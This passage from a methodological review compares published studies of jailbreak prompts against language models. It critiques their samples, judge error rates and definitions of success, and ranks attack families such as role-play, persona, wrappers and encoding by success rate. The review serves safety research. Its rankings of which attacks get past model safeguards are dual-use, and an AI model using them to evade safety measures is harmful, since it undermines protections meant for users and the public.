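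Replies to different families of real jailbreak prompts differ in style. Shen and colleagues used a separate tool to measure offensive language and found it in more than 22% of replies to Toxic prompts and 19% of replies to Narrative prompts, but in only 0.01% of replies to Basic prompts. A judge that scores tone would rank these families very differently from one that scores usable information.

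Yu and colleagues defend the lenient rule by arguing that a model that engages with a harmful request at all has broken its policy and given the attacker an opening. This is reasonable when testing whether a model follows its policy, but StrongREJECT's criteria are more relevant for estimating how much harm a family of prompts could do.

### PrompTrend and where prompts come from

In their PrompTrend results, published in July 2025, Gasmi and colleagues ranked prompts by source as well as by technique. They tested their 198 items, each in 71 altered forms, on five Claude models and four OpenAI models.

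| Source | Items | Success rate, all models | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Discord comes first overall, but only because of the Claude models. On OpenAI's models, GitHub is ahead, but the differences are tiny. Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that all the differences between the two companies' models are small in practical terms, even where statistically significant.

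The significance tests are also too optimistic. For Discord prompts on Claude, the paper gives a 95% range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range is this narrow because thousands of altered copies are counted as separate evidence, although the researchers had only 85 items from Discord. This is the same problem as having only five prompts per family, but with more prompts and far more repetition.

The success rates may also count ideas that people posted repeatedly more than once. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests and say that the total includes retries after technical failures. But the total is exactly $312 \times 71 \times 9$, and they had 312 usable items before they removed near-duplicates, so they seem to have tested all 312.

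Shen and colleagues' results only slightly support Discord's lead. Of the 16 prompts from small families with an ASR above 95%, eight came from Discord. Discord supplied a third of all the jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub, so by chance we would expect about five of the 16 to come from there, and eight or more about one time in eight.

PrompTrend's ranking of techniques also needs care, because it compares alterations that the researchers applied to collected prompts. Emotional appeals had the highest success rate (4.9%), ahead of harmless padding (4.4%), role-play (3.5%) and the better of two listed encodings (2.7%). Each rate therefore depends on how well the alteration combined with what the prompts already contained. Adding role-play to a prompt that already has a persona may achieve little, even if the persona is what made the prompt work.

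The paper also gives success rates of 11.3% and 16.9% for prompts with low and moderate risk scores, which don't fit its overall rate of 2.0%. Those figures come from 22,152 tests, a ninth of the total. Gasmi and colleagues may have counted an altered prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models, but they don't say so.

### The MLCommons results of October 2026

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark is a more controlled comparison, though it also includes prompts that weren't collected in the wild. Maple and colleagues took attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They applied these attacks to 264 requests covering 11 kinds of harm, and also sent each request unaltered. They tested eight models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B.

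The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. Role-play and template jailbreaks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding, direct override and the two categories that alter a request's surface ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. If each category covered a similar mix of requests, role-play added about 25 points to the baseline, and these weaker categories added one to four.

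This is the largest gap between families in any of these studies, but it is based on only 11 attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories are represented by a single attack. The researchers excluded one other attack because their automatic judge couldn't handle it. They also tried several configurations of each attack and kept the ones that worked best in trials, so they compared well-tuned examples rather than typical ones.

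The judge is a bigger problem. On replies that people had labelled, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates applied throughout the benchmark, a true unsafe rate of $t$ would produce a measured rate of

$$m = 0.836\,t + 0.379\,(1-t)$$

If the judge had made false alarms as often on the benchmark as on the labelled set, even a model that never gave an unsafe reply would have scored 37.9%, more than the worst category did. The judge must therefore have made them less often on the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because it included more plain refusals. But if false alarms were more common on role-play replies than on others, some of role-play's lead would come from the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues warn that these errors may vary between attacks and that the absolute rates aren't precise.

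The effect of the attacks also varied greatly between models. Attacks raised the unsafe rate by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. The overall average implies almost no net change for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked. Those three may have recognised the attack and refused, as GPT-3.5 did after its November 2023 update, or failed to understand the altered request. Because MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by category, outsiders can't check whether role-play succeeds most often on the larger models or only on the smaller ones.

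### Why old and new rates don't compare

The MLCommons figure of 18.7% is no easier to compare with the 68.5% for GPT-3.5 in 2023 than PrompTrend's 2.0% is, because the studies differ in much more than their models:

| Study | Prompts | Requests | What counts as success | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Popular shared prompts, unaltered | 390 questions, many of which models answered anyway | The reply answers the question | 41.0% on GPT-3.5 |
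| Yu and colleagues | Shared prompts without negative votes | A sample of 161 harmful requests | Anything except a refusal | Not given with the results |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Community posts, altered in 71 ways | Whatever each post contained | The model produces harmful content | Not given with the results |
| Maple and colleagues | Published attacks, tuned in trials | 264 requests that most models handled safely | The reply endorses the harm or gives usable help | 11.1% |

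Where there is a baseline, subtracting it helps account for differences in the requests, but it can't correct for the choice of prompts or the definition of success. Maple and colleagues won't compare their average increase of 7.6 points with the 19.8 points in an earlier version of their own benchmark, because they had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

Comparing the order of the families is safer than comparing their success rates, since some of these differences affect every family in a study. Across studies, persona and role-play prompts tend to succeed more often than prompts that mainly change the form of the text. Yu and colleagues found that virtual AI simulation outperformed structured response, and Maple and colleagues found a much larger gap between role-play and encoding. The results from PrompTrend's alterations and the classroom contest at Sapienza fit the same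 pattern.

The pattern may not hold for a given model. Claude v1.3, for instance, resisted role-play better than encoding. Encoding's average may also be low partly because some models are too weak to decode the text.

Other parts of the rankings don't match. Structured response is the weakest family in Yu and colleagues' study, while wrappers and schemas are nearly the strongest in the MLCommons benchmark. The two labels sound alike, but Yu and colleagues' family includes translation and text continuation, so the studies may not contradict each other. Direct override does poorly in the MLCommons benchmark, yet it is one of the techniques in Shen and colleagues' Advanced family, which always combines it with other techniques.

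The pattern across topics is more consistent than any ranking of families. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the unsafe rate for violent crime from 1.6% to 16.7% and lowered it for sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%. Shen and colleagues' results for fraud and political lobbying show the same pattern. This is partly because a topic with a low baseline has more room to rise. Even so, both studies suggest that jailbreak prompts make the most difference on requests that models otherwise refuse most reliably.
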